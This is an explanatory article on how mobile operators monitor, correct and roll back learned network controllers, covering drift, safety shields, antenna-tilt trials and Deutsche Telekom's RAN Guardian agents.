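# Operator feedback and drift monitoring for learned controllers in telecommunications networks

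## Learned controllers in telecommunications networks and how they are supervised

A learned controller is a trained model whose outputs change the settings of a telecommunications network, either directly or after a person approves them. Mobile operators have begun to use such models instead of engineers and fixed rules for tasks such as tilting antennas and dividing radio capacity between services. A bad setting can drop calls across a neighbourhood, and an engineer cannot find the cause by inspecting the model's weights. Operators therefore need ways to monitor these controllers, correct them and, if necessary, switch them off.

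### Base stations, cells and controllers

A base station is a fixed radio installation that exchanges signals with the phones around it. Each of its antennas covers an area called a cell, and a mast commonly serves three cells, each facing a different way. The base stations and their antennas make up the radio access network (RAN), which connects phones to the operator's core network and, through it, to other networks. Because cells overlap, most settings in a RAN affect neighbouring cells as well as their own. For example, tilting an antenna further down improves reception near the mast and reduces interference in the next cell, but phones at the edge may lose coverage.

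*Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) surveys the settings that researchers have assigned to learned controllers. These include transmit power, each service's share of capacity, when a phone moves to another cell, and when a lightly used radio sleeps to save energy.

Most base stations are closed products from a single vendor, and operators find them hard to reconfigure (Boeira, Baena and colleagues, 2026, *Performance Characterization of dApps in Open Radio Access Networks*). The Open RAN (O-RAN) design splits the base station into parts with open interfaces between them and adds two controllers on which operators can install programs. Programs on the faster, "near-real-time" controller are called xApps, and those on the slower, "non-real-time" controller are called rApps. Both use key performance indicators (KPIs), which are measured quantities such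 as throughput, delay or dropped calls. The slower controller can also send policies to the faster one, which lets people influence decisions that are too quick for them to watch.

### Reinforcement learning in one example

Many of these controllers are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score and gradually shifts towards actions that score well. *SymbXRL* (Duttagupta, Jabbari and colleagues, 2025) examined one such controller in a network emulator. The controller shares radio capacity between three services: broadband for video and downloads, traffic from large numbers of sensors, and traffic that needs very short delays.

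The *state* is what the controller observes, here ten measurements of three KPIs (bit rate, packets sent and data waiting in the queue) for each of three services, or 90 numbers in all. The *action* is how the controller divides 50 resource blocks, the units in which a base station allocates spectrum, among the services, and which of three scheduling rules it picks for each service to decide whose turn it is. There are 1,176 ways to split the blocks with at least one per service and 27 combinations of scheduling rules, which makes 31,752 possible actions at each step.

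The *reward* is the score. Duttagupta and colleagues worked with two versions of the controller, one whose reward put more weight on the bit rate of broadband and one whose reward put more weight on a short queue for the low-delay service. The *policy*, written π(a|s), is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns a state s into an action a or into probabilities over actions. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards,

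J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, between 0 and 1, discounts the future. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of one received now.

Trying actions on customers is risky because an untrained policy may cut throughput or switch phones back and forth between cells. As Lu and colleagues note, researchers usually train in simulators, emulators or closed testbeds instead. The policy is then first exposed to real traffic and radio conditions after deployment.

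### How fast the control loops run

| Where the decision runs | Time scale | Typical decisions | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The base station itself | Under 10 milliseconds | Which phone transmits next, where a beam points | Set limits in advance |
| Near-real-time controller (xApps) | 10 milliseconds to 1 second | Handover, load balancing, capacity shares | Set limits in advance, watch, stop the program |
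| Non-real-time controller (rApps) | Above 1 second, often minutes or hours | Sleep modes, service targets, policies for xApps | Approve actions if the loop is slow enough |
| Network planning | Hours or days | New sites, frequency plans | Approve each change |

The control loops in the fastest row leave little time for software to run. Boeira and colleagues describe a program that listens for interference in radio samples from the base station and sends back a command. The whole exchange, including processing and network delay, must fit into 10 milliseconds, so half a millisecond of overhead takes up 5 percent of the available time. *dApps* (2025) proposes placing such programs inside the base station because loops through xApps and rApps are too slow for this purpose, but the O-RAN specifications do not yet include them as a standard tier.

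A person needs at least a few seconds to read and judge a proposal, which rules out approval in the first two rows. The one-second boundary is an engineering convention and doesn't mark the point at which a person has time to approve an action. An rApp that acts every five seconds counts as non-real-time but still leaves no time for a considered decision. Lu and colleagues place capacity allocation and traffic steering at seconds to minutes, and energy saving and the scaling of services at minutes to hours. Approval becomes realistic somewhere around the slower end of that range.

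The volume of proposals limits human approval as much as the speed required. According to *Understanding O-RAN* (2022), a non-real-time loop may cover more than 1,000 devices. If each of 1,000 cells produced one proposal an hour and an engineer spent 30 seconds on each, the operator would need more than eight engineers doing nothing else. Backlogs add further delay, whether a person or software handles the requests. *SoK* (2026), by Li, Li and colleagues, tested software that interprets requests to a network. The software met a 10-second deadline for every request that arrived alone, but for none when about five arrived each second.

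Li and colleagues also give a reason to be wary of published timing claims. Of the 139 groups of papers they reviewed, 50 claimed that a decision method fitted a control loop or time budget, and four of those 50 backed the claim with matching measurements.

### In the loop, on the loop

With a human *in the loop*, a person approves each action before it takes effect. With a human *on the loop*, the controller acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or reverse its actions. How useful on-the-loop supervision is depends on the intervention delay, the time from the start of a fault until a correction takes effect. A controller that acts every 200 milliseconds makes 300 decisions in the minute an engineer might take to notice a problem and respond.

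An operator who disagrees with a controller can change its action, the goal or constraint behind that action, or the data it learns from. Changing the action is the most direct option. For example, an engineer may restore an antenna's previous tilt after a live controller has changed it. This corrects one decision but leaves the policy unchanged, so the controller will take the same action the next time it encounters the same state.

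Changing the goal means altering the reward and retraining, which has a broader but less predictable effect than one might hope. When Duttagupta and colleagues compared their two versions, the one rewarded for short queues in the low-delay service did only slightly better on that service than the one rewarded for broadband speed. They concluded that adjusting the weights was not enough to tune the controller's actions. A penalty in the reward does not guarantee a minimum either, since gains elsewhere can outweigh it. If the low-delay service must never have fewer than five blocks, it is better for the operator to set that as a separate constraint and have a filter block or replace any action that breaks it. The filter works at machine speed, so it can protect control loops that are too fast for a person to follow.

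Changing the training data is even slower. Engineers might remove a week of faulty measurements or add records of their own overrides, then retrain the policy and validate it. The records are often hard to use. Lu and colleagues observe that networks may log measurements, commands and outcomes through separate services and at different times, so someone has to work out which command led to which outcome and which policy version issued it.

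Sometimes the right correction is to stop using the model. *Fallback* means switching from the learned controller to a fixed, non-learned rule. *BRAIN* (2026) includes a rule in its comparison of controllers that could serve as a fallback. It divides resource blocks by fixed priority weights and gives services weighted turns. *Rollback* means returning to an earlier, validated model or to the fallback. For both, the operator must have kept the old version and know that it still works. Lu and colleagues found no common O-RAN convention for how a rollback command should reach a controller.

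### Three ways to drift

People on the loop need to know when to step in, and a controller that worked last month may not suit the network now. *Drift* is a change after training that makes a model less suited to its task. Write X for the inputs and Y for the outcome that goes with them. Tziouvaras, Bertalanič and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Learning Approach to Feature Drift Detection in Wireless Networks*, start from the identity

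P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X).

Either factor can change while the other stays put, or both can change together.

A change in P(X) means that the model receives different inputs. Tziouvaras and colleagues used a model to infer a transmitter's position from signal readings in a campus park. With the transmitter in the same spot, readings at one receiver ranged from −102 to −78 dBm in winter and from −108 to −82 dBm in spring (dBm is a logarithmic measure of power, and numbers closer to zero are stronger). The spring readings were weaker because leaves had come out and were absorbing the signal. The foliage also changed which position a given reading pointed to, so P(Y|X) probably changed too. Drift in a live network may well involve both kinds of change.

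A change in P(Y|X) means that familiar inputs lead to different outcomes. Suppose a new base station starts up nearby. The low-delay service has the same queue and gets the same twelve blocks, but each block now carries less data because of interference, so the queue takes longer to clear. A monitor that checks only whether the inputs look normal will not raise an alarm at first.

The policy itself can also change, usually through retraining, so that π_new(a|s) ≠ π_old(a|s) for some states even though the radio environment is the same. The two capacity controllers in *SymbXRL* behaved very differently under the same traffic profile. The broadband version kept the broadband allocation high and steady and responded to traffic mainly by switching scheduling rules, while the low-delay version varied its allocations much more. If an operator retrained from one to the other, engineers would need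 to recheck everything they had come to expect of the old controller.

### Why a controller is harder to monitor than a forecaster

A traffic forecaster is fairly easy to check because the operator can compare its forecast for the next period with the traffic that actually occurs. The forecast does not affect that traffic unless somebody acts on it. *ADORN* (Subudhi, Chirumamilla and colleagues, 2026) treats an average error above 25 percent of mean traffic as a sign of drift.

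A controller's actions, by contrast, shape its own data. If it gives the low-delay service more blocks, that service's queue shrinks, and the shorter queue is part of the next state. In the notation above, P(X) depends on π. A retrained policy will therefore shift the distribution of its inputs even in a stable network, and a detector that monitors only P(X) cannot distinguish this shift from one caused by a change in customers' behaviour.

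Rewards also come late. Moving phones to a neighbouring cell relieves the original cell immediately but may congest the neighbouring one several minutes later. By then the controller has taken many other actions that could equally have caused the congestion. The measurements are delayed too, because the network samples, averages and transports them before the controller receives them.

The hardest problem is that logs do not record the correct action. A log might show that the controller assigned 20 blocks and that delay was 30 milliseconds, but not what would have happened with 25 blocks. Operators can run a second controller in shadow mode, feeding it live measurements without applying its outputs, and see where the two disagree. Lu and colleagues stress that this comparison cannot settle which controller was right, because an action that was never applied has no outcome.

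In practice, operators monitor indirect measures such as accumulated reward, KPIs, input statistics and response time. These are useful but ambiguous, since reward can fall because the policy is out of date or because a football match has filled the cell and no policy could have done well. Keeping some comparable cells under the fixed rule would help to separate these cases, but those cells would lose the controller's benefits. 3GPP, the body that writes mobile-network standards, has also worked on model monitoring.

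### Surrogates and fidelity

When outcomes cannot show whether an action was sensible, engineers can try to read the policy itself. Brik, Chergui and colleagues argue in *Explainable AI in 6G O-RAN* (2023) that operators trust learned models less because they cannot understand how the models decide, and that this holds back adoption. One remedy is a *surrogate*, a simpler, readable model trained to imitate the policy. Engineers feed recorded states to the policy, note the action it chooses in each, and fit a model such as a decision tree to the pairs. For example, one branch of the tree might move blocks to the low-delay service if the low-delay queue is long and broadband traffic is light.

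A surrogate is useful only as far as it behaves like the original. *Fidelity* measures this, most simply as the share of decisions on which the two agree. For a policy π, a surrogate g and N recorded states s₁ to s_N,

fidelity = (1/N) · Σ 1[g(sᵢ) = π(sᵢ)],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the two actions match and 0 if they do not. If π gives probabilities, π(sᵢ) here stands for its most probable action. Agreement on 940 of 1,000 states gives a fidelity of 0.94.

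The fidelity score can overstate how well a tree explains the policy. If a policy picks the same action in 90 percent of states, a tree with no branches that always gives that action scores 0.90 but explains nothing about the other 10 percent, which may contain the emergencies. The formula also counts all mismatches equally, so if the policy gives 20 blocks, a surrogate that gives 19 is penalized as much as one that gives 2. High fidelity does not show that the policy is good, since a tree can imitate a bad controller perfectly.

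Fidelity is also measured for a particular policy on a particular set of states. Retraining changes π but leaves the tree as it was. New traffic can have a similar effect without retraining if it moves the network into states where the tree and the policy always disagreed, but which were too rare in the old records to lower the score. An engineer who still relied on the old tree would then be supervising the controller with a description that no longer matches its behavior.

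## Antenna tilt control by reinforcement learning in live networks

Operators have let learned controllers change antenna tilt in live networks since about 2021. Tilt changes slowly compared with other radio network settings. In one early trial in Malaga, Spain, several days passed between changes. Engineers had time to check the controller's proposals, but none of them did.

### How tilt affects a cell and its neighbours

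Remote electrical tilt lets software change the angle of an antenna's beam without a site visit. On flat ground, the centre of a beam from a 32-metre mast lands about 460 metres away if it points 4 degrees below the horizontal, and about 230 metres away at 8 degrees. Phones off the centre receive less power. Xu, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Site-Specific Cell Shaping*, model the vertical loss in decibels as

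12 · (Δ/β)²,

where Δ is the angle between the phone and the centre of the beam and β is the beam's vertical width. Take a width of 10 degrees and tilt the antenna from 4 to 8 degrees. A phone 460 metres away loses 1.9 decibels, or about a third of its signal power. A phone 900 metres away, which another mast serves, receives 3.8 decibels less interference from this antenna, a cut of more than half.

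Connection quality depends on both effects, because it is a ratio:

signal from the phone's own cell / (signals from all other cells + noise).

An antenna's tilt affects the numerator of this fraction for the phones it serves and the denominator for phones served by other antennas. Phones also tend to connect to the cell with the strongest signal, so tilting an antenna down can shift phones at the edge of its cell to the next cell and congest it. Buildings also block some signal paths and reflect others. Xu and colleagues note that the same settings can therefore perform very differently at two sites.

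Engineers traditionally set antenna tilt using fixed rules based on past performance. Testing every combination of angles is infeasible, since 16 angles for each of 127 antennas give about 10¹⁵³ possibilities.

### Ericsson's method

*Remote Electrical Tilt Optimization via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vannella, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2020) reports that the risk of degraded service still confined reinforcement learning for tilt to simulators. *AI*, a short article by the Swedish equipment maker Ericsson, describes how the company then used the technique in two live networks.

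Training starts in a digital twin, a software model of a network. Ericsson uses two kinds. A simulator models hypothetical networks and captures general trade-offs. An emulator reproduces part of a real network and is more accurate, but it needs much more data.

The pre-trained controller then moves to the live network. It reads each cell's KPIs, changes some tilts slightly, waits for new measurements, calculates the reward and updates its policy before the next round. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Common Policy for Antenna Tilt Optimization* (2023), by an Ericsson team in Malaga, uses steps of one degree. Each cell has its own agent, but all the agents share one policy, so experience from any cell improves the policy for all of them. This also limits feedback, since engineers who retrain the policy to fix one cell may also change its behaviour in the others.

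The reward for changing a cell's tilt also includes the effect on its closest neighbours. Suppose a down-tilt raises a cell's own score by 4 points and lowers the scores of three neighbours by 2 points each. If only the cell's own score counted, the reward would be +4 and the controller would learn to repeat the change. With the neighbours included at full weight, the reward is 4 − 3 × 2 = −2, so the controller learns to avoid it. This coordinates the cells without solving for all the tilts at once.

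### The trials in Malaga and Ticino

MásMóvil, a Spanish operator, wanted less congestion and faster downloads during busy hours in Malaga. Ericsson selected 127 of 267 4G cells for tilt changes, all on one carrier in the 1,800 MHz band. It monitored the others to provide a benchmark and to calculate their neighbours' rewards. The controller made eight rounds of changes in five weeks. By Ericsson's account, busy-hour download throughput per user rose 12 percent and congestion fell almost to zero, while traffic stayed about the same. No expert took part in the decisions or filtered the changes before they went live.

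In Ticino, in southern Switzerland, Swisscom needed to reduce emissions from its 800 MHz cells to make room for a new low-band layer, because Swiss rules strictly limit radiated power. Ericsson selected 100 of 163 4G cells and adjusted transmission power first, then tilt. It judged its emulator accurate enough to calculate the final power values without trial and error in the live network. Power fell by 10 percent and download throughput rose by 12 percent.

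Ericsson then ran another round of both steps to find the limits of the method. The total power cut reached 20 percent, but the throughput gain shrank to 5.5 percent. Software can find this trade-off, but the operator still has to decide how much throughput to give up for a further power cut. The Malaga trial used small steps, which limited the harm any one round could do. Setting power in one step removed that protection, so an error in the emulator could have been applied in full to 100 cells.

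Both results are company claims about live networks, and Ericsson's article omits much of the information needed to check them. It describes no randomized control group. The 140 monitored cells in Malaga are a poor substitute because tilt changes in neighboring cells affected them too. A sounder trial would divide the area into well-separated clusters and randomly choose which ones the controller runs. The article also gives no margin of error, no count of cells that got worse and no rollback record. Readers cannot tell whether anyone reversed a change, or how bad a result would have led to a reversal.

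The article does not date the trials either, but the reference list in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Common Policy for Antenna Tilt Optimization* dates the article to June 2021, so both trials had produced their results by then. A product brochure, Ericsson (2022), dates the first deployment of the wider product family to 2021 and describes the approach as "risk-free". That description is hard to reconcile with the 2023 paper, in which learning deteriorated after about the fourteenth step in simulation. The Malaga trial ended after eight rounds, too early to show whether the same problem would occur in a live network.

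### CaRL in the northeastern United States

A field trial with a large US operator tested CaRL, a controller that steers traffic instead of tilting antennas. *Cascade Reinforcement Learning with State Space Factorization for O-RAN-based Traffic Steering* (Sun, Jung and colleagues, 2023) describes the controller, which adjusts six settings that govern when phones move between cells, such as the spare capacity below which a cell may offload phones.

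CaRL combines several small policies. A neural network called the factorizer estimates which type of situation a cell is in and gives each policy a weight cᵢ. The final action is the weighted average

a = c₁μ₁(s) + c₂μ₂(s) + … + c_Mμ_M(s),

where μᵢ(s) is the action that policy i proposes in state s and the weights add up to 1. When engineers take CaRL to an area with different traffic, they can add a policy that starts as a weighted average of the old ones, then fine-tune it. This is a cheaper response to drift than retraining from scratch.

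Sun and colleagues trained CaRL on records from a cautious hand-written rule and penalized it for straying far from the actions in those records. They tested it in two areas, one near highways and one residential, each with three base stations and 12 cells. The operator's usual settings ran from Tuesday to Saturday in one week, and CaRL ran on the same days in another week with similar traffic. With CaRL, average throughput was about 18.5 percent higher and handovers were about 57 percent higher.

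The increase in handovers matters because each one can briefly interrupt a connection. CaRL's reward counts only throughput, so an engineer who tracked only the reward would have missed the increase. Sun and colleagues monitored handovers separately, found a drop rate of about 0.02 percent and judged the extra handovers acceptable. The trial has a clearer baseline than Ericsson's, but with one week on each side of the comparison, weather or local events could account for part of the difference.

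The researchers also fitted a decision tree to the factorizer's outputs. In the tree, radio frequency and time of day mattered much more than how busy the cells were. The researchers give no fidelity score for the tree, but if it is accurate, a school holiday could lead CaRL to weight the wrong policies, because time of day would no longer predict traffic well.

### Tilt products in 2026

Vendors now sell tilt controllers as rApps. Ericsson lists one, RET Cell Shaper, that uses reinforcement learning and, according to the company, automates every step from data collection to carrying out the change. Ericsson claims an 11 percent gain in download throughput across a group of cells in a highly congested network. Its hardware page, *Remote Electrical Tilt*, gives the figure as "up to" 11 percent.

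The RET Cell Shaper listing also carries the label "Closed loop: No". Ericsson does not explain the label, but it presumably means that a person or another system has to release the changes. Ericsson's *AirHop Auptim® AI/ML Remote Electrical antenna Tilt Optimization rApp* labels a rival product from the US company AirHop "Closed loop: Yes". AirHop's software adjusts tilts as conditions change during the day and compensates for lost coverage when a cell fails.

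Ericsson's *rApps for best user experience* reports live use of its cell-shaping products in New York State and says that they produce proposals in minutes instead of weeks. If two rApps make contradictory proposals, the platform that runs them applies the one with the largest expected benefit, so software already overrides some learned controllers. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Verizon and Ericsson Advance AI-Native RAN Operations with Nationwide EIC Rollout* reports that Ericsson and the US operator Verizon claim download gains of up to 8.9 percent for a related product that also sets beam width.

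In Japan, Rakuten Mobile had been running a tilt model for two years by April 2024 and had moved from weekly to daily adjustments. Rakuten Symphony's *AI models in production* (2024) says in one passage that spectral efficiency, the amount of data carried per unit of spectrum, improved by 25 percent, and in another that it doubled. The discrepancy is not explained, so neither figure is much use as evidence.

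Researchers are also trying language models for antenna tilt control. Xu and colleagues used them to choose tilts and beam widths without a human in the loop, though only in simulation.

### Comparing each action with a safe baseline

Around the time of the trials, Ericsson researchers published several designs for safer tilt control. The company's article on the trials mentions none of them. The results below all come from simulation.

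*A Safe Reinforcement Learning Architecture for Antenna Tilt Optimisation* (Aumayr, Feghhi and colleagues, 2020) describes a program, called a safety shield, that sits between the learned controller and the network. The controller proposes to tilt an antenna down, tilt it up or leave it alone. One or more baselines, such as the operator's existing tilt rules, also propose actions, and the shield selects which action is sent to the antenna. Safety here means doing at least as well as a baseline whose performance the operator already accepts.

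Aumayr and colleagues tested two ways for the shield to choose among proposed tilt changes. In one, a separate model trained on earlier tilt changes predicts how each proposal would affect coverage, capacity and interference, and the shield applies the proposal with the best predicted effect. This model can also drift if, for example, a new building changes how signals travel, and its predictions may then be wrong for exactly the cells that need protection.

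The alternative transfers control gradually. At each decision the shield follows a baseline with probability k and the controller otherwise, with k starting close to 1. After every w training episodes, it compares the average reward of the last w episodes with that of the w episodes before them, and updates

k ← max(0, k − d) if the average has not fallen, and leaves k unchanged if it has.

Aumayr and colleagues chose d = 0.1 and w = 2, so the controller needs about 20 episodes to gain full control even if every comparison goes well.

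This rule never raises k, so if the network changes after the controller has taken over and the reward collapses, the baseline does not regain control. The method makes the early stages of learning safer, but an operator who wants automatic fallback has to add it separately.

In a simulated city with 21 cells and 2,000 phones, an unshielded controller at first performed well below the baseline while it was exploring. Both forms of the shield kept performance close to the baseline during that period. The shielded controllers later beat the baseline in most cases, though they learned slightly more slowly than the unshielded one. The design also needs a trustworthy baseline, which an operator may not have in a newly built area.

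Vannella and colleagues apply the same principle during training, using a record of the baseline's past decisions. If the record has too few examples of an action in similar conditions, the new policy must copy the baseline's behaviour for that action. Among actions with enough examples, it can choose whichever appears to work best. The engineer sets how many examples are enough. A very high threshold reproduces the baseline, and a threshold of zero removes the protection.

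### Intents that block actions

A baseline shows what has worked before, but an operator may want to state directly what must not happen. *Safe RAN control* (Nikou, Mujumdar and colleagues, 2021) lets engineers do this with *intents*, which are requirements written in a logic that includes "always" (□) and "eventually" (◇). For example, □ covHigh means that coverage must always be high.

Software first collects records of states, actions and results from a simulated network. It keeps the measurements that the intent mentions, sorts their values into coarse ranges and estimates how often each action leads from one range to another. It then searches this simplified model for sequences of events that break the intent. The shield blocks any action with at least a 10 percent chance of starting such a sequence.

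Consider an invented case with the intent □ covHigh. A cell is congested, its antenna points 7 degrees down, and the controller proposes 8 degrees. In similar simulated states, 4 percent of down-tilts led directly to low coverage. Another 30 percent led to a borderline state, in which coverage still counted as high but fell to low at the next step a quarter of the time. Over two steps, the estimated risk is

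0.04 + 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.115.

At 11.5 percent, the risk is over the limit, so the shield blocks the down-tilt and the controller must either keep the current angle or tilt the antenna up. A one-step-ahead check would have estimated the risk at 4 percent and allowed the change. The cell stays congested, and the engineer can accept that, relax the limit or relieve the congestion another way.

Nikou and colleagues built an interface that shows chosen actions in blue and blocked ones in red. An engineer can pick a cell, view its KPIs, select an intent from a list and compare results with the shield on and off. The display makes the shield's decisions easier to understand than the controller's, since it shows that an action was blocked under a particular intent but not why the controller proposed it.

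The shield reduced risk in Nikou and colleagues' results but did not ensure safety, although they describe it as doing so. Under one intent, the share of safe states rose from 76 to 81.6 percent, which leaves almost a fifth unsafe. In another comparison, the number of unsafe states fell from 994 to 639. The shield allows actions with a risk below 10 percent, and the risk estimates come from a simplified model of a simulated network. The constraint did not hurt performance, and total reward under the first intent was 68.5 percent higher with the shield than without it.

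Intents are hard to write correctly. Nikou and colleagues translate one of their formulas as "SINR, coverage and quality are never degraded together" (SINR is the signal ratio described above). As written, the formula requires all three to be good at all times, which is much stricter. They describe another formula as meaning that the antenna "never overshoots" into distant areas, but it requires only that the antenna stop overshooting at some point. An engineer who chose formulas by their English descriptions would expect different constraints from the ones the shield enforces. An intent can also be impossible to satisfy, in which case someone has to revise it by trial and error.

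### What operators can correct, and when

| Design | What people can set | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Ericsson's live controller | The reward, the cells it may change, the amount of exploration | A reported way to reject a single change |
| CaRL | The reward, extra policies for new areas | A limit on handovers in the reward |
| Baseline shield | The baselines and how much weight each gets | A direct way to object to one action |
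| Learning from baseline records | How much evidence the policy needs before it departs from the baseline | Any correction between training runs |
| Symbolic shield | The intent, the risk limit, whether the shield is on | A way to approve one blocked action as an exception |

Most of these controls act on goals and constraints, which makes them clumsy for correcting a single bad action, such as a tilt that cuts off a hospital car park. The baseline shield would be the easiest to extend to handle such corrections. It already sends the applied action back to the controller, so if an engineer's override went through the shield, the controller would learn from the override instead of the action it had proposed.

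Operators in the Malaga trial would have had ample time for such overrides. The trial ran eight rounds in five weeks, about one every four days, with at most 127 changes in each. If each change took 30 seconds to review, a round would take up to about an hour, and the whole trial up to about eight and a half hours. CaRL's simulated version updated its settings every 15 minutes. For 12 cells, that is 1,152 decisions a day, more than the Malaga controller could have made in five weeks.

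Even an hour of review may achieve little if engineers approve everything. The effects of 127 linked changes are hard to judge by eye, and a one-degree change in tilt rarely looks alarming. Engineers would probably do better to focus on cells that got worse after the previous round, cells that cover critical sites, and antennas that the controller keeps moving in the same direction.

Engineers can also review changes afterwards if the system stores the old angles. Suppose a bad tilt takes effect at midnight on Monday night, dropped calls increase during Tuesday's evening peak, and an engineer restores the old angle at nine on Wednesday morning. The intervention delay is 33 hours, most of it spent waiting for the evening peak and then for the engineer's next shift.

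## Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian agent and human approval

The German operator Deutsche Telekom has run an AI system called RAN Guardian in its live radio network since November 2025. The system looks for public events that could overload nearby base stations and adjusts the network to cope. According to a company press release, *Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud Collaborate for Superior Network Experience* (Geelen, 2026), it autonomously triggered over 100 corrective actions in its first month. The company is now extending such systems to the rest of its network and plans to keep human approval for critical changes. Its press releases and fact sheets on these systems do not specify which changes count as critical.

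### From an event listing to a network change

Deutsche Telekom (2025) announced the launch of RAN Guardian on November 13, 2025. It consists of several agents, which are programs that use a language model to interpret information and use other software to act on it. Geelen's launch announcement describes three steps.

Suppose a town advertises a Christmas market. The first agent finds it by searching online directories and social media, adds it to a list, estimates its size, works out its location and automatically checks the information. The second agent assesses whether nearby antennas can carry the expected traffic and follows their measurements live during the event. If the load gets too high, it recommends an action. A third agent carries this out, for example by reallocating capacity or changing a setting, and records the action and its outcome.

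People could step in before an event or during it. Most events are listed days or weeks ahead, so an engineer could check the plan for the market during normal working hours. A measure proposed during the event is more urgent, because the crowd may have gone home before anyone on call looks at it. The launch announcement does not mention an approval step at either point.

Mistakes in the first step can carry through to the later ones. If a listing gives the wrong date, the system checks capacity for the wrong evening. Live measurements offer some protection because they show a crowded cell regardless of what is on the event list, but only at sites the system is monitoring. Deutsche Telekom gives no error rate for the list.

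### A language model in place of a trained policy

RAN Guardian uses Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose language models. Unlike the tilt controllers in Malaga and Ticino, it does not seem to rely on reinforcement learning. Deutsche Telekom does not mention a reward function or a policy trained on network measurements in its descriptions of the system.

A language model can use information that is not in any KPI, such as an announcement of a parade. Engineers can also correct it by rewriting its instructions, which takes far less time than retraining a policy. The effects of a rewrite are hard to predict, though, because an instruction added for Christmas markets may also change what the model does at football matches.

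Language models can also give their reasons in words. Deutsche Telekom promises in *MINDR*, a fact sheet on RAN Guardian's successor, that "structured, explainable reasoning" underlies every decision. But a language model can write a plausible reason that has little to do with how it produced its output. Engineers who rely on such reasons face the same problem as with a surrogate, but have no fidelity score to check.

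According to the launch announcement, the third agent documents actions and outcomes "to continuously improve performance". The announcement does not explain how. Engineers might read the records and adjust thresholds, the agents might look up last year's market before planning this year's, or someone might retrain a model on the records. Only retraining would change the model's weights, so "learning" may mean something quite different here than it does for a tilt controller.

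With any of these methods, the system could wrongly learn that an adjustment worked. RAN Guardian acts when a site is unusually busy, and traffic at such sites tends to fall anyway as people leave. A log of actions and outcomes would therefore show improvement after many adjustments that had no effect. To find out which adjustments helped, Deutsche Telekom would have to leave some comparable sites unadjusted, or at least compare the results with those from similar events in earlier years.

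The underlying model can also change. Deutsche Telekom's *RAN Guardian Agent* (2025), a fact sheet from March, describes a system built on Gemini 2.0, but by its launch in November the system used Gemini 2.5. Such an upgrade can alter the system's behaviour even if the network, the instructions and the list of events stay the same. This is drift in the policy itself, and it calls for the same checks as a retrained controller.

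### The company's figures

All the published results are company claims about a live network. According to Geelen's 2026 release, the system took over 100 actions at Christmas market events in the first month, or about three a day. At 30 seconds each, an engineer could review them all in less than an hour a month, so workload is unlikely to be the reason for letting the system act alone. A more plausible reason is that someone would have to be available during the event, usually in the evening.

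According to the same release, RAN Guardian "has identified 237,000 events" for 2026. These are almost certainly public gatherings rather than network faults. The release came out around the start of March, so a figure "for 2026" makes more sense as a calendar for the year than as a count of faults so far. Abdu Mudesir, the Deutsche Telekom board member responsible for technology, also spoke of planning for over 240,000 events in Germany, including Christmas markets, in an interview with TelecomTV (2026). The figure counts the events the first agent found and doesn't measure how often the network needed help.

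For Carnival in February 2026, RAN Guardian identified around 130 events and parades, each expected to draw more than 10,000 people. It checked all 611 mobile sites serving these events beforehand and monitored most of them live. Five sites, or 0.8 percent, reached peak load, and the system adjusted them during the events.

This could mean that the checks worked well or that the network already had enough capacity, since Carnival takes place every year and engineers may have strengthened the busiest sites long ago. The release does not include download speeds or dropped calls at the five sites before and after the adjustments, so readers cannot tell whether customers there noticed any benefit.

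The size of the time savings is also unclear. The launch announcement describes processes that used to take roughly an hour and now take a few minutes. According to the 2026 release, the time needed to manage a major event fell "from hours to around a minute", an improvement of more than 95 percent. That percentage would fit a cut from one hour to two minutes or from three hours to one minute. The system may have become faster between the two releases, or the releases may describe different tasks.

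Neither release specifies when the measured time starts and stops. If the figures cover only analysis and planning, they exclude the time taken to detect a problem and the time for a correction to take effect, both of which count towards the intervention delay.

### Which changes need a person

Deutsche Telekom's managers have described human control in different ways. TelecomTV's *Deutsche Telekom outlines rapid progress towards being AI native* (2025) reports a talk by Ahmed Hafez, who leads the company's network strategy. Speaking of its agents in general, Hafez said that a human team reviews what they do but that the company lets them make most decisions. Each agent chooses from a finite list of safe actions and logs its actions and their results, and people can stop it at any time, so humans are supervising on the loop. Mudesir, however, told TelecomTV in March 2026 that the company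 keeps a "human in the loop" for control. In the strict sense, that cannot apply to the actions RAN Guardian triggered autonomously, though people may approve other kinds.

The finite list is probably the strongest safeguard in Hafez's account, because only a listed command can reach the network, whatever text the language model produces. The symbolic shield for antenna tilt, described earlier, is more flexible because it checks each action against the cell's current state. An action on a fixed list may be safe on most evenings but harmful on others. For example, moving capacity towards a market could leave too little for a hospital next door.

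MINDR covers the transport and core networks as well as the RAN. A wrong change in the core network can affect customers across the country, whereas a wrong setting at one site affects a neighbourhood. A central program coordinates specialized agents that trace a fault across these networks, check one another's explanations and "recommend or initiate" a remedy. The mutual checks should catch some mistakes, but agents built on the same Gemini models may make the same ones, so agreement among four of them is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent engineers.

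In March 2026, Deutsche Telekom planned the first production releases of MINDR for later that year. By October, the company was keeping human approval for critical changes as it moved towards more autonomous networks, according to *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation* (Tomás, 2026). The MINDR fact sheet promises remedies "in a controlled manner" but does not sort actions into risk classes.

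Deutsche Telekom's *How much should an AI agent be allowed to decide* (2026) comes closest to defining critical behaviour, but it covers a different product, agents for business customers. There, an agent's behaviour becomes critical if it places an order without proper controls, changes master data or accesses sensitive information. None of these criteria would help an engineer classify a change to a base station.

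A simple calculation shows why approval by risk class makes sense. Let p be the share of recommendations that are wrong, q the share of wrong ones that a reviewer catches, H the harm from a wrong action and D the average cost of waiting for the review. Approval is worthwhile if

p · q · H > D.

As an invented example, suppose one recommendation in 100 is wrong and reviewers catch 80 percent of those. If a wrong adjustment at a Christmas market would cause 2,000 customer-minutes of poor service, review prevents an average of 0.01 × 0.8 × 2,000 = 16 customer-minutes per recommendation. But if 500 people have a poor connection while an engineer takes five minutes to approve the remedy, the wait adds 500 × 5 = 2,500 customer-minutes, so it is better to let the system act.

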